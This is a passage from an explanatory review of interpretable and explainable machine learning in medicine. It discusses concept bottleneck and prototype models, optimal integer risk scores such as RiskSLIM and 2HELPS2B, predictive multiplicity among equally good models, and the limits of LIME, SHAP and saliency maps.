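*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that most real lists are incomplete in this way, so a model without any leakage must be inaccurate. The remedy is to let the extra information through but keep it separate from the named concepts. The paper tested this on photographs of birds, using only 22 named features such as wing colour. A strict bottleneck identified 48% of the birds correctly, while a hybrid with 500 additional unnamed scores identified 73%.

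Correcting named concepts usually works poorly in hybrids of this kind, because f can rely entirely on the unnamed scores. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore added a loss term that penalises errors in the prediction f makes when the named scores are replaced with their true values. This trains f to use the named concepts when they are right. With this term, correcting concepts improved the hybrid's accuracy. On average, 4.3 of the hybrid's five heaviest weights for each species matched those of the strict model, compared with 2.0 without the term.

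Espinosa Zarlenga asks by what definition such a model is less interpretable than a strict one. Lipton's decomposability is one, because it requires every input to have a meaning and 500 of this model's inputs have none. But the hybrid is better than a model with hidden leakage. Its last step is a weighted sum, so software could show a clinician what share of the total came from named findings. A large unnamed share would be a good reason to look at the image again.

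### Findings labelled by reports and language models

Asking radiologists to record ten findings on every image is expensive, so developers look for labels elsewhere. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, took theirs from the written reports that accompany chest X-rays. A program searched 40,083 reports for phrases that a radiologist had listed, allowed for negations such as "no effusion", and marked each of 11 concepts as present or absent. Some of the concepts, such as "infection" and "pneumonitis", are barely findings, and a clinician learns little when a model's reason for predicting pneumonia is that it found an infection.

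Their last step runs from disease to finding, as in a medical textbook. Each disease j has a strength ηⱼₖ, the chance that it produces finding k by itself, and a small constant λₖ covers findings with no listed cause (it is unrelated to the λ in the loss):

P(finding k) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) × Π (1 − ηⱼₖ), multiplied over the diseases present

As an invented example, suppose pneumonia produces opacities with strength 0.3, heart failure does so with strength 0.2, and the constant is 0.05. A patient with both diseases then has opacities with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 47%. Bayes' rule converts such probabilities into the probability of each disease given the findings.

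A radiologist had restricted the model's links to findings that each disease can produce. When Rafferty and colleagues removed these restrictions, the model learned a link of strength 0.46 from a collapsed lung to an "unremarkable" X-ray. Like the asthma term in the pneumonia model, this error was visible because the last step was readable. The restricted model was also more accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.80 compared with 0.76.

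A vision-language model can supply labels with less human effort by scoring how well an image matches a phrase such as "striped". A language model can propose the phrases too, so nobody has to label anything. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested models that use these scores on artificial images of single objects of known shape, colour and texture. They measured how well each model identified the object, then replaced its learned last step with the correct rule for combining concepts. The correct rule should work if each score measures the concept it is named after.

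| Source of concept labels | Accuracy with the learned last step | Accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP, a vision-language model | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector guided by text | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would give about 3%. The model trained on Grounding DINO's labels therefore identified every object from scores that were almost unrelated to the scores' names, and its accuracy did not reveal this. Random errors did little harm because they cancel out over many images, but systematic errors, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water, do not cancel out. A medical equivalent would be marking a collapsed lung wherever there is a chest drain.

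Schmalwasser and colleagues also replaced the concepts with random weighted sums of the network's internal values. On a standard set of photographs, predictions from these meaningless scores were about as accurate as predictions from the same number of named concepts. Knowing 2a + 3b and a − b is enough to solve for a and b, and in the same way f can use enough random sums to recover what the network had computed before the bottleneck. High accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the names are right when the list of concepts is long.

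These were not medical images, and a vision-language model trained on X-rays might label X-rays better. But medical researchers already use the approach. In *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, a vision-language model scores the clinical features of a skin lesion and a large language model produces the diagnosis. The last step is now a black box as well, so the method loses the main advantage of the bottleneck.

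*Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* tests a model that classifies bowel polyps. Setting any one concept score to zero changed the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy, initially 93.8%) by less than one percentage point. The paper compares this to an endoscopist weighing many features together. The same result would occur if the concept scores all carried much the same information, whatever their names, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

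### Comparing a mammogram with stored cases

Some features are easier to show than to name. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) presents a prototype network for breast masses that a radiologist has already located on a mammogram. The network classifies the edge of the mass as circumscribed (sharp), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards), and then estimates the chance of cancer.

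The network's early layers divide the image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and describe each patch with 512 numbers. The model stores 11 prototypes, each of them the description of a patch from a training image: four circumscribed, three indistinct and four spiculated. For every patch and prototype, it computes the squared distance d between the two descriptions and converts it into a similarity:

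similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, a distance of 1 gives 0.7, and a distance of 9 gives 0.1. The model averages the nine most similar patches for each prototype, and a weighted sum of the 11 averages gives a score for each type of edge. These three scores determine the probability of cancer:

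m = −16 × (circumscribed) − 10 × (indistinct) + 6 × (spiculated)

P(cancer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m − 155)/100))

Scores of −10, −5 and 20 would give m = 330 and a probability of 85%. A radiologist can trace the probability back to the spiculated score, then to a prototype, and then to the part of the mass that the model matched with it. The same design works for signals, with stretches of EEG from earlier patients as the stored examples. Researchers have tested one such model with people who read EEGs.

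Barnett and colleagues started with 1,136 images from 484 patients at Duke University's hospitals. They excluded 620, more than half, because the edge of the mass was obscured or of a rare type, so the model does not cover such masses. On 78 test images, its AUROC for classifying the type of edge was 0.95, the same as an ordinary network's. Its AUROC for predicting cancer was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for the ordinary network and 0.91 for radiologists, although with only 75 cases the model's confidence interval runs from 0.74 to 0.94. Even a perfect explanation of the probability might not change what happens to the patient. Barnett and colleagues point out that doctors recommend a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 2%, so 5% and 95% lead to the same decision.

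### Similar to whom?

Barnett and colleagues first used an existing prototype network without changes. It was accurate on validation images, but its matches often lay outside the mass, in tissue that has no bearing on the type of edge. A radiologist then marked the relevant parts of the edge on 30 images, and the researchers added a penalty for similarity anywhere else. With the penalty and some other changes, 94% of the most strongly matched area fell within the mass, up from 51%. But only 41% fell on the parts of the edge the radiologist considered relevant, up from 24%.

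The model can match the right part of an image for the wrong reason. It compares patches using 512 unnamed numbers, so two patches may count as similar because of their brightness or grain when a radiologist would compare their spikes. The display shows the two patches side by side, but the viewer has to guess what they have in common. *Proto-Caps* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by tying each prototype to a specific feature of appearance, which brings the method closer to a concept bottleneck and requires labels for those features.

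Developers rarely test whether clinicians agree with the matches, and when they do, the tests are small. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, two radiologists rated five benign and five malignant prototypes from a model for three-dimensional mammograms, and generally found the benign ones more acceptable. *CaliDent-Net* reports that a clinician judged 38 of 40 stored dental X-rays consistent with the predicted diagnosis. That clinician was a co-author and knew what the model had predicted, as the paper acknowledges. Consistency with the diagnosis was also too easy a test, because two X-rays can both show a filling without being alike in any way that explains the prediction.

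### The readable step and the opaque one

In both designs, only the last step can be decomposable, provided it is a weighted sum or a similar formula and its inputs mean what their names say. A model can be called a concept bottleneck without meeting either condition. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, developers typically keep the last step linear, or at least make its output move in one direction as each concept increases. But in the knee model of Koh and colleagues, the last step was a small neural network with about 3,000 weights. When they replaced it with a weighted sum, correcting the findings helped less, for reasons they could not explain.

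In all these models, the network that finds the concepts or computes the similarities stays opaque. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* likewise says that built-in explanations do not turn a deep network into a white box and that researchers must still validate them. Accurate scores for a finding do not show how the network produces them. Margeloiu and colleagues traced which pixels influenced the concept "wing pattern" in the bird photographs and found that it depended on the entire bird, even with independent training. They caution that the tracing methods may be at fault. If the methods are sound, a bone-spur score could similarly depend on the narrowing that often accompanies spurs, and would then mislead in the unusual knee that has only one of the two.

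Named concepts let clinicians check the opaque part's output against the image. A radiologist cannot see a "62% risk of pneumonia" on an X-ray but can see whether the heart is enlarged. Developers can also publish the model's accuracy for each finding, so that clinicians know which findings to check most carefully. In the chest model of Rafferty and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.87 for an enlarged heart but only 0.72 for consolidation, a main sign of pneumonia. Prototypes offer a weaker check, because a clinician can reject an obviously bad match but cannot confirm the reason for a good one.

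Few developers have built models around named concepts or prototypes. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 studies published up to the end of 2024. Seven used concepts, prototypes or causal models, while 82% added a post-hoc explanation to a black box.

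## Algorithmic transparency: what is known about the training procedure

Algorithmic transparency depends on whether the training procedure always reaches a solution, and whether that solution is the best and only one. Mathematicians can prove all three properties for some clinical models, but the proofs cover only the training records, not future patients.

### When training has a single answer

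Training a logistic regression means looking for the weights with the lowest loss, a measure of how badly the predictions fit the records. With a ridge penalty, the loss is

loss = (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢzᵢ)) + c × Σ bⱼ²

Here yᵢ is +1 if patient i had the outcome and −1 if not, and zᵢ is the patient's total from the regression. A patient who had the outcome adds 0.31 to the sum if the predicted risk was 73%, and 2.13 if it was 12%. The last term penalizes large weights, and the developer chooses its strength, c.

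The first part of this loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Training therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest loss, but many sets of weights may tie for that lowest loss. The ridge penalty curves upwards in every direction, so adding it leaves only one best set. Two teams with the same records and the same c will therefore get the same model, whatever weights their software starts from.

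Without a penalty, there may be no best model. Suppose a finding is present in every patient who had a seizure and absent in every patient who did not. If the finding is coded as +1 or −1 and the model has one weight, b, and no constant, the average loss is 0.69 at b = 0, 0.31 at b = 1, 0.007 at b = 5 and 0.00005 at b = 10. The loss keeps falling as b grows, so the software stops at some arbitrary large number. Such a perfect split can easily occur in small data sets with rare findings. A ridge penalty with c = 0.05 gives a single best weight of about 1.6.

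The lasso, another common penalty, penalizes the size of each weight instead of its square. It sets many weights to exactly zero, which makes it popular for short models, but its solution may not be unique. If two billing codes always occur together in the training data, weights of 0.8 and 0 give the same predictions on that data and the same lasso penalty as 0.4 and 0.4, but they give different predictions for a later patient who has only one of the codes. Ridge regression always splits the weight equally in this case, because its penalty is 0.64 for the first pair and 0.32 for the second.

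Even the ridge proof holds only for a fixed c. Developers usually try several values of c and keep the one that scores best on held-back records, using one of several possible metrics. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* reports that models chosen with different metrics performed similarly overall but classified many patients differently.

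### Greedy trees, optimal trees and neural networks

The usual way to train a decision tree is greedy, meaning it picks the best question at each step without looking ahead. In an invented example where this can fail, a drug comes in a high and a low dose, and patients do badly if the dose does not suit their kidneys.

| | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys | 50% readmitted | 10% readmitted |
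| Failing kidneys | 10% readmitted | 50% readmitted |

With equal numbers of patients in each cell, asking only about the kidneys gives two groups with a 30% risk each, and so does asking only about the dose. If 32% of older patients and 28% of younger ones return, the greedy method asks about age first. If the tree is limited to two questions per patient, it then has only one left and can never separate patients with a 10% risk from those with a 50% risk. A tree that asks about the kidneys and then the dose separates them perfectly and is just as easy to read.

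Programs for optimal sparse trees search for the best tree of a given size. With 20 yes-or-no findings, there are 7,220 trees that use two different findings to classify each patient and about 758 million that use three. The programs avoid examining every tree by calculating limits on how well whole families of trees can perform. If no tree that starts with age can beat the best one found so far, they discard every such tree. This proves that the final tree is the best of its size on the training records, but the search can take a very long time when there are many findings.

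Neural networks have neither guarantee. Reordering the hidden units of the three-unit network from earlier gives six different sets of weights with identical predictions, so its best solution cannot be unique. These reorderings are harmless, but the error surface can also have separate valleys that give different predictions, and the random starting weights determine which valley training ends in.

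### Training a point score to a proven optimum

A point score looks simpler than any of these models, but finding the best one is hard because the points must be whole numbers. With 87 candidate inputs and points from −5 to 5, there are about 500 trillion scores with exactly six items. Developers have traditionally avoided the search by fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights, or by asking a panel of experts.

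Rounding weights to whole numbers can seriously damage a score by removing items from it. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, give the example of the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, eliminating half of the items. A common remedy is to scale up the weights before rounding so that the largest becomes 5. This keeps the ranking of patients roughly intact but exaggerates their risks. For example, a total of 1 corresponds to a risk of 73%, but if scaling triples the total to 3, the predicted risk rises to 95%. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, tested this remedy on 961 mammography records. Its AUROC was 0.846, about the same as the 0.843 of their own method, but its predicted risks differed from observed risks by 16.2 percentage points on average, compared with 5.0 for their method.

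Their method, RiskSLIM, looks for the best whole-number score directly. It chooses the points λ to minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢzᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of items with non-zero points)

where zᵢ is now the patient's total, including a constant, and every λⱼ is a whole number, for example from −5 to 5. C₀ is the price of an item. At 0.01, an item stays only if it lowers the average loss by at least 0.01. Developers can instead set C₀ close to zero and cap the number of items.

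RiskSLIM solves this with cutting planes. The loss is convex if the points can take any value, so its tangents never rise above it. Several tangents together form a simple lower bound on the loss, and this bound is much quicker to minimise than the loss itself.

A score with one item and no constant is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose 80% of patients with the item had a seizure. One point would predict a risk of 73% and two points 88%, so neither matches exactly. The computer starts with the tangent to the loss curve at 0 points. At each step, it finds the whole number of points where the tangents give the smallest lower bound on the loss, calculates the true loss there, and adds a tangent at that number. The gap is the share of the best loss found so far that further search might still remove.

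| Tangents at | Next candidate | Lower limit | True loss of candidate | Best loss so far | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −0.807 | 1.007 | 0.693 | over 100% |
| 0, 5 | 1 | 0.393 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 23% |
| 0, 5, 1 | 2 | 0.444 | 0.527 | 0.513 | 13% |
| 0, 5, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0% |

At the last step, the lower limit on the loss equals the best loss found, which proves that no whole number has a lower loss than 1 point. The computer did not need to try 3, 4 or any negative number.

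This simple version stalls on larger problems because each added tangent makes the best whole-number candidate harder to find. On artificial data with 20 inputs, it got stuck at the 86th step and still had a poor score after six hours. Ustun and Rudin therefore combined the tangents with a search that allows fractional points and branches when a solution contains them. If the best solution gives an item 2.4 points, the search splits into scores that give the item at most 2 points and scores that give it at least 3. It drops any branch whose lower limit is worse than the best score so far. On the same data, this method found a score within 10% of the optimum in nine minutes and the optimum itself in just under four hours. It spent the remaining time narrowing the gap between the best score and the lower limit.

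The gap is useful even when it is not zero. Ustun and Rudin allowed 20 minutes for each of six data sets, with at most five items per score. The gap reached 0.0% on two of them, including the mammography records, and between 3.5% and 27.8% on the others. For a score that predicts income from census data, the loss was 0.385 and the gap 9.7%, so a score with a loss as low as 0.348 could not be ruled out. One of the rounding methods they tested for comparison found a score with a loss of 0.383, so the first score was good but not optimal.

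### How RiskSLIM produced 2HELPS2B

RiskSLIM produced the seizure score 2HELPS2B. Ustun and Rudin worked with neurologists at Massachusetts General Hospital on 5,427 EEG recordings, 12.5% of which were followed by a seizure within 24 hours. They limited the score to six items so that physicians could check it, and required each item to point in the medically expected direction, so that a past seizure could not lower the risk. RiskSLIM then selected the items, the points and the constant of −3. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four-fifths of the records and tests on the rest, the AUROC was 0.819 and the predicted risks were off by 2.7 percentage points on average.

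The neurologists later asked for a quicker version with at most four items and restrictions on which EEG features could appear together. RiskSLIM solved this problem to an optimality gap of 0.0% within 20 minutes, producing a score with an AUROC of 0.801. This certificate of optimality applies to the four-item score, not to 2HELPS2B. Scores from the rounding methods that met the same conditions reached only about 0.75. The shortfall arose before rounding, since a penalised regression with at most four items and unrounded weights reached only 0.742. A team that had tried only these methods could easily have concluded that no score meeting the restrictions would do better. A fifth item raised the AUROC to 0.816, but the gain was not worth the extra time needed to read the EEG.

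A certificate of optimality covers only the search, not earlier steps such as data collection. Ustun and Rudin describe the EEG recordings as coming from 41 hospitals, but the abstract of the clinical paper that introduced the score, *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, names three. An auditor who wants to know which hospitals' patients were in the training data has to ask the developers.

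### What FasterRisk gives up for speed

RiskSLIM becomes much slower when there are many correlated inputs. In tests by Liu and colleagues with a 15-minute limit, it finished on the mammography data but ran out of time on a set of criminal records when the score had more than two items. Their own program, FasterRisk, takes minutes.

FasterRisk builds an ordinary regression one item at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each size. It then swaps single items to collect other models that are nearly as good, and turns each of these into a point score by trying about 20 multipliers. Multiplying the six weights above by 3.45 and rounding gives 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, so every item stays in the score. Unlike simple stretching, FasterRisk divides the total by 3.45 again to calculate the risk, which keeps the probabilities realistic.

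What it gives up is the certificate. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much the rounding can raise the total loss over all n patients:

increase ≤ √( n Σᵢ Σⱼ (lᵢxᵢⱼ)² uⱼ(1 − uⱼ) )

Here uⱼ is the fractional part of weight j, and lᵢ is a number below 1 that reflects how strongly patient i's loss reacts to a change. A whole-number weight adds nothing to the limit, and a weight halfway between two whole numbers adds the most. But the limit applies only to the difference between the score and the regression it came from. That regression may not be the best one, because the search assumes that a good six-item model contains a good five-item model. Keeping ten candidates makes a failure like that of the greedy tree less likely but cannot rule it out.

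FasterRisk nevertheless had consistently higher AUROCs than RiskSLIM, even when Liu and colleagues let RiskSLIM run for an hour. This is partly because FasterRisk's multipliers let it choose from many more scores. A proof of optimality covers only the family of scores being searched, so a program without such a proof can find a better score by searching a larger family.

### Equally good models that disagree about a patient

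The models that FasterRisk collects are a sample of the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose loss is close to the lowest:

loss(model) ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest loss

The name "Rashomon" comes from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Leo Breiman introduced it to statistics in 2001. FasterRisk usually sets the tolerance ε to 0.3, which is generous. When models in the set give conflicting predictions for the same patient, researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

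Three published scores for the mammography data estimate the chance that a breast lesion is malignant. One is RiskSLIM's proven optimum, and the other two come from FasterRisk, which fitted them to four-fifths of the records. The FasterRisk scores had AUROCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on the remaining fifth. The table applies all three scores to a patient with an oval mass and none of the other shape or margin findings that the scores count.

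| Age | RiskSLIM optimum | First FasterRisk score | Second FasterRisk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26.9% | 22.8% | 27.8% |
| 50 | 26.9% | 22.8% | 34.6% |
| 65 | 50.0% | 42.4% | 57.9% |

The second FasterRisk score adds a point for patients aged 45 or over and ignores the oval shape, while the first subtracts 2 points for the shape and has no item for being 45 or over. Both choices are easy to read, and the data give little reason to prefer either. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) lists several measures of such disagreement. The simplest is the prediction range, which is the difference between the highest and lowest predicted risk. For the 65-year-old, it is 15.5 percentage points. A difference of this size would not affect the decision to take a biopsy, since doctors already recommend one when the risk is above 2%, but it could change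 what they tell her beforehand.

Disagreement between models matters more when their predictions lie on both sides of a treatment threshold. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, trained five types of model on data from 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, using the same six inputs. Plain logistic regression, ridge regression and a small neural network all had an AUROC of 0.84. For one patient, these three models estimated the risk of a clot at 1.1%, 2.8% and 1.2% respectively. The cut-off for suspecting a clot was 2%, so only ridge regression would have flagged this patient.

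Both regressions have excellent algorithmic transparency, because training has a single solution for each. They also had the same AUROC, yet using them in the clinic would have led to very different decisions. Ridge regression pulls every prediction towards the average risk, which was 19%, and it put all 6,087 patients above the cut-off, so it would not have ruled out a clot in anyone. Plain regression ruled out a clot in 31% of the patients who had none, and missed about 2% of the clots. The difference came from the choice to use a ridge penalty, and a proof that training has a single solution does not show whether that choice was a good one.

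*Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk* (Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho, 2026) compared five black-box models for predicting death from COVID-19 in Brazilian hospitals, each with an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.86. All five classified 66.5% of the test patients correctly and 11.5% wrongly. The models disagreed on the other 22%, so whether those patients were classified correctly depended on which model the hospital chose.

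Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, isolated the effect of the random start. For each combination of five medical image collections and four network designs, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which the networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasound. The ultrasound result is less serious than it may seem, because one differing prediction out of 50 was enough to count as disagreement, and there were only 546 ultrasound images to train on. Whether the networks were equally good is also debatable. By the main test, only two of the 1,000 were worse than the best of their group, but a test that compared them image by image found many more differences.

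Lockfisch and colleagues suggest using several networks and leaving a case to a clinician unless all the networks agree. This made the remaining predictions more accurate, but the method cannot catch an error that all the networks share. It would also be easy to apply to point scores, since software can add up three scores as easily as one.

How much good models disagree is an open question. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that even a large set of good models may mostly agree, so worst-case calculations can overstate disagreement. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites evidence that predictions vary most near decision thresholds and that this variation disproportionately affects minority groups. Averaging disagreement over all patients would hide both patterns.

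### Retraining at another hospital

Developers and auditors gain most from a well-understood training procedure, especially when a hospital retrains a model on its own patients. *Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear Integer Models* (Profitlich and Sonntag, 2019) describes a web page built for this purpose at the Charité hospital in Berlin. A kidney specialist picks an outcome, such as transplant rejection within a week, and selects the inputs, and RiskSLIM then produces a score. Profitlich and Sonntag did not test whether the scores helped anyone.

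If a ridge regression changes after retraining, the cause must be the data or the settings, because the training procedure is deterministic. An auditor can rerun it and should get the same weights. With a neural network, the auditor would first have to train several copies to see how much of the change came from random variation in training. A certificate of optimality also helps narrow down the cause of a problem. If a new score performs badly even on its own training records and the optimality gap is 0.0%, more computing time will not help, and the team should look at the score's inputs or restrictions.

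Retraining a point score can still change it unexpectedly. Ustun and Rudin note that redundant inputs produce several optimal scores, so retraining on a few hundred new records could replace one item with a near-equivalent. Staff would then have to learn a new score for no real benefit. A pool of good scores is more useful here than a single optimum because the hospital can choose the one closest to what its staff already know.

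Replacing the risk table is often enough to adapt a score to a new hospital. Suppose the odds of a seizure there are twice as high at every 2HELPS2B total. The risk for a total of 2 should then rise from 27% to 42%. RiskSLIM's constant must be a whole number, so the smallest possible increase, from −3 to −2, would raise that risk to 50%. Keeping the points and printing 42% in the table is simpler and more accurate.

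None of these guarantees protects against a change in patients. A convergence proof shows that training found the best fit to the records it received, and it would be just as valid for records from the wrong hospital. Performance can also differ widely between hospitals even when models are trained separately at each one. Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho did this at five hospitals, and the AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.90 at one with 456 patients and 0.67 to 0.72 at another with 1,776. The choice of hospital affected AUROC far more than the choice of algorithm. For 2HELPS2B, the evidence that it works on new patients comes from the validation by Struck and colleagues in 2,111 patients, and that evidence would be equally strong if a panel had made up the points.

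A clinician at the bedside may notice none of this, because the score shows 27% whether its optimality gap was 0% or 30%, and whether or not another score would have given 40%. Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, point out that most clinical models give a single figure without its uncertainty, and argue that this should change. The doctor of the 65-year-old with the oval mass would learn more from a display that read "42% to 58%, depending on the score" than from a certificate of optimality.

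## Explanations added to models that are not transparent

When two point scores disagree about a patient, a doctor can see which items cause the disagreement. Tree ensembles and most neural networks, by contrast, have none of the three forms of transparency, so their developers often add a post-hoc explanation. Fotopoulos and colleagues found that 53% of cancer-imaging studies with these explanations used visual methods such as heat maps, and 36% scored the relevance of each input.

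### Fitting a simple model around one patient

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It works with any black box, because it only needs to run the model and read the output. Suppose a model predicts flu for a patient who is sneezing and has a headache but no fatigue. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the case, each with some of these facts removed, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a short linear model g to the black box's predictions f by minimising

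error = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is an altered copy and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the patient. The output is a list of a few facts with weights. Here sneezing and headache would count towards flu, and the lack of fatigue against it.

These weights describe the black box only for inputs similar to the patient's, and someone has to choose how similar they must be. Suppose a model uses body temperature to predict the risk of death.

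| Temperature | 35°C | 36°C | 37°C | 38°C | 39°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 20% | 14% | 10% | 16% | 28% |

For a patient at 36°C, a straight line fitted to the three nearest temperatures falls by 5 percentage points per degree, so a higher temperature appears to lower risk, but a line fitted to all five rises by 1.8 points per degree, so it appears to raise it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes this as a trade-off between the simplicity of the approximation, the size of the region it covers and its accuracy there. A clinician who sees only the weights cannot tell which region the developer chose.

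Ribeiro and colleagues admit that no linear explanation may be faithful if the black box is highly nonlinear even for cases close to the patient's. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. They also tested LIME on models whose workings they knew, which used at most ten words to classify each product review. LIME found more than 90% of the words that mattered. This is good evidence that LIME works on small models, but those are also the easiest to understand without it.

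### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP, the method behind the chart of arrows for the ICU patient, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The "winnings" are the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction, and the "members" are the inputs. The share of input i is

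φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, M is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the average prediction once the inputs in S are known. In effect, SHAP reveals the patient's inputs one at a time, measures how much each one changes the prediction, and averages each input's changes over all possible orders.

Take an invented model that predicts a return to intensive care from two findings, with a quarter of all patients in each cell.

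| | No confusion | New confusion |
|---|---|---|
| No high-flow oxygen | 10% | 10% |
| High-flow oxygen | 14% | 30% |

The average predicted risk is 16%. It is 22% for patients on high-flow oxygen and 20% for confused patients. A patient with both findings has a predicted risk of 30%, which SHAP divides as follows.

| Order | Oxygen adds | Confusion adds |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen first | 22 − 16 = 6 | 30 − 22 = 8 |
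| Confusion first | 30 − 20 = 10 | 20 − 16 = 4 |
| Average | 8 | 6 |

The display would start at 16%, add 8 percentage points for oxygen and 6 for confusion, and arrive at 30%. The starting value and the inputs' shares always add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive division that has this property, gives nothing to absent inputs, and never reduces an input's share when its effect grows.

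If the confusion cleared, the risk would fall to 14%, but a physician could easily take the 6 points to mean that it would fall to 24%. The 6 points compare this patient with an average that already includes many confused patients. The display also doesn't show how the findings combine. A second model with risks of 2% for neither finding, 14% for confusion alone, 18% for oxygen alone and 30% for both would produce the same arrows. In that model the effects of the two findings add together, whereas in the first model confusion affects the risk only for patients on oxygen.

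When inputs are correlated, SHAP can also give a share of the prediction to an input the model ignores. Suppose a model ignores confusion and predicts 30% for patients receiving oxygen and 10% for the rest. Half of the patients receive oxygen, half are confused, and 80% of the confused patients receive oxygen. Learning that a patient is confused then raises the expected prediction from 20% to 26%, so confusion gets a share of 3 points even though the model never uses it. Treating the inputs as independent, a shortcut that Lundberg and Lee allow, gives confusion the correct share of zero, but the software must then run the model on combinations of values that rarely occur in patients. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, note that attackers can fool SHAP and repeat the advice to exclude such unrealistic cases from the calculation.

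Exact calculation is also slow because a model with 26 inputs has about 67 million sets of inputs, so general-purpose software estimates the shares from a sample. Whether exact or estimated, a share does not show that an input causes the outcome. *From principles to practice*, which covers the governance of clinical AI, recommends stating on the screen that SHAP describes the model's behaviour and not causal relationships.

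### Heat maps

A saliency map is a heat map of the image regions that influenced a trained network's prediction. The simplest way to make one is to cover part of the image and measure how the prediction changes. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* describes this method for lung cancer screening, where software masks one region of the scan after another and records the change in the malignancy score. If covering a nodule lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.30, the map highlights that nodule. If a scan contains two nodules and either is enough for a high score, covering one changes the score little, so both can look unimportant.

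Masking requires many runs of the network per scan. Gradient methods are faster, because they calculate how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, does the calculation at the network's last convolutional layer, where the image has shrunk to a coarse grid, so its heatmaps show smooth blobs.

A saliency map shows only which regions of an image mattered, so maps for different labels can be almost identical. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes two maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Rudin complains that researchers usually show the map only for the correct label, which hides the problem.

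### Why a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong

Rudin's main argument applies to any explanation that comes from a second model. If the explanation matched everything the black box computes, the hospital could discard the black box and use the explanation instead. If it does not match, it must misrepresent the black box for some patients. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that users who cannot tell when it is wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

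When an explanation model and the black box make different predictions for a patient, software can easily detect the mismatch and suppress the explanation. It is harder to detect an explanation that matches the black box's prediction but misstates how the black box reached it. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict re-arrest. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses only those two can look as if it used race. Similarly, an explanation could attribute a patient's readmission risk to a poor neighbourhood when the black box had used only earlier admissions.

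The argument is weaker against explanations that do not try to replace the model. The statement "Without the confusion, the model would have predicted 14%" is exactly true of the invented model, and anyone can check it by running the model again. Rudin separately answers that a correct explanation may omit so much that it makes no sense, as in the example of the husky and the flute. A separate explanation is therefore either wrong somewhere or incomplete, though it may still be useful, depending on what it omits and who is using it.

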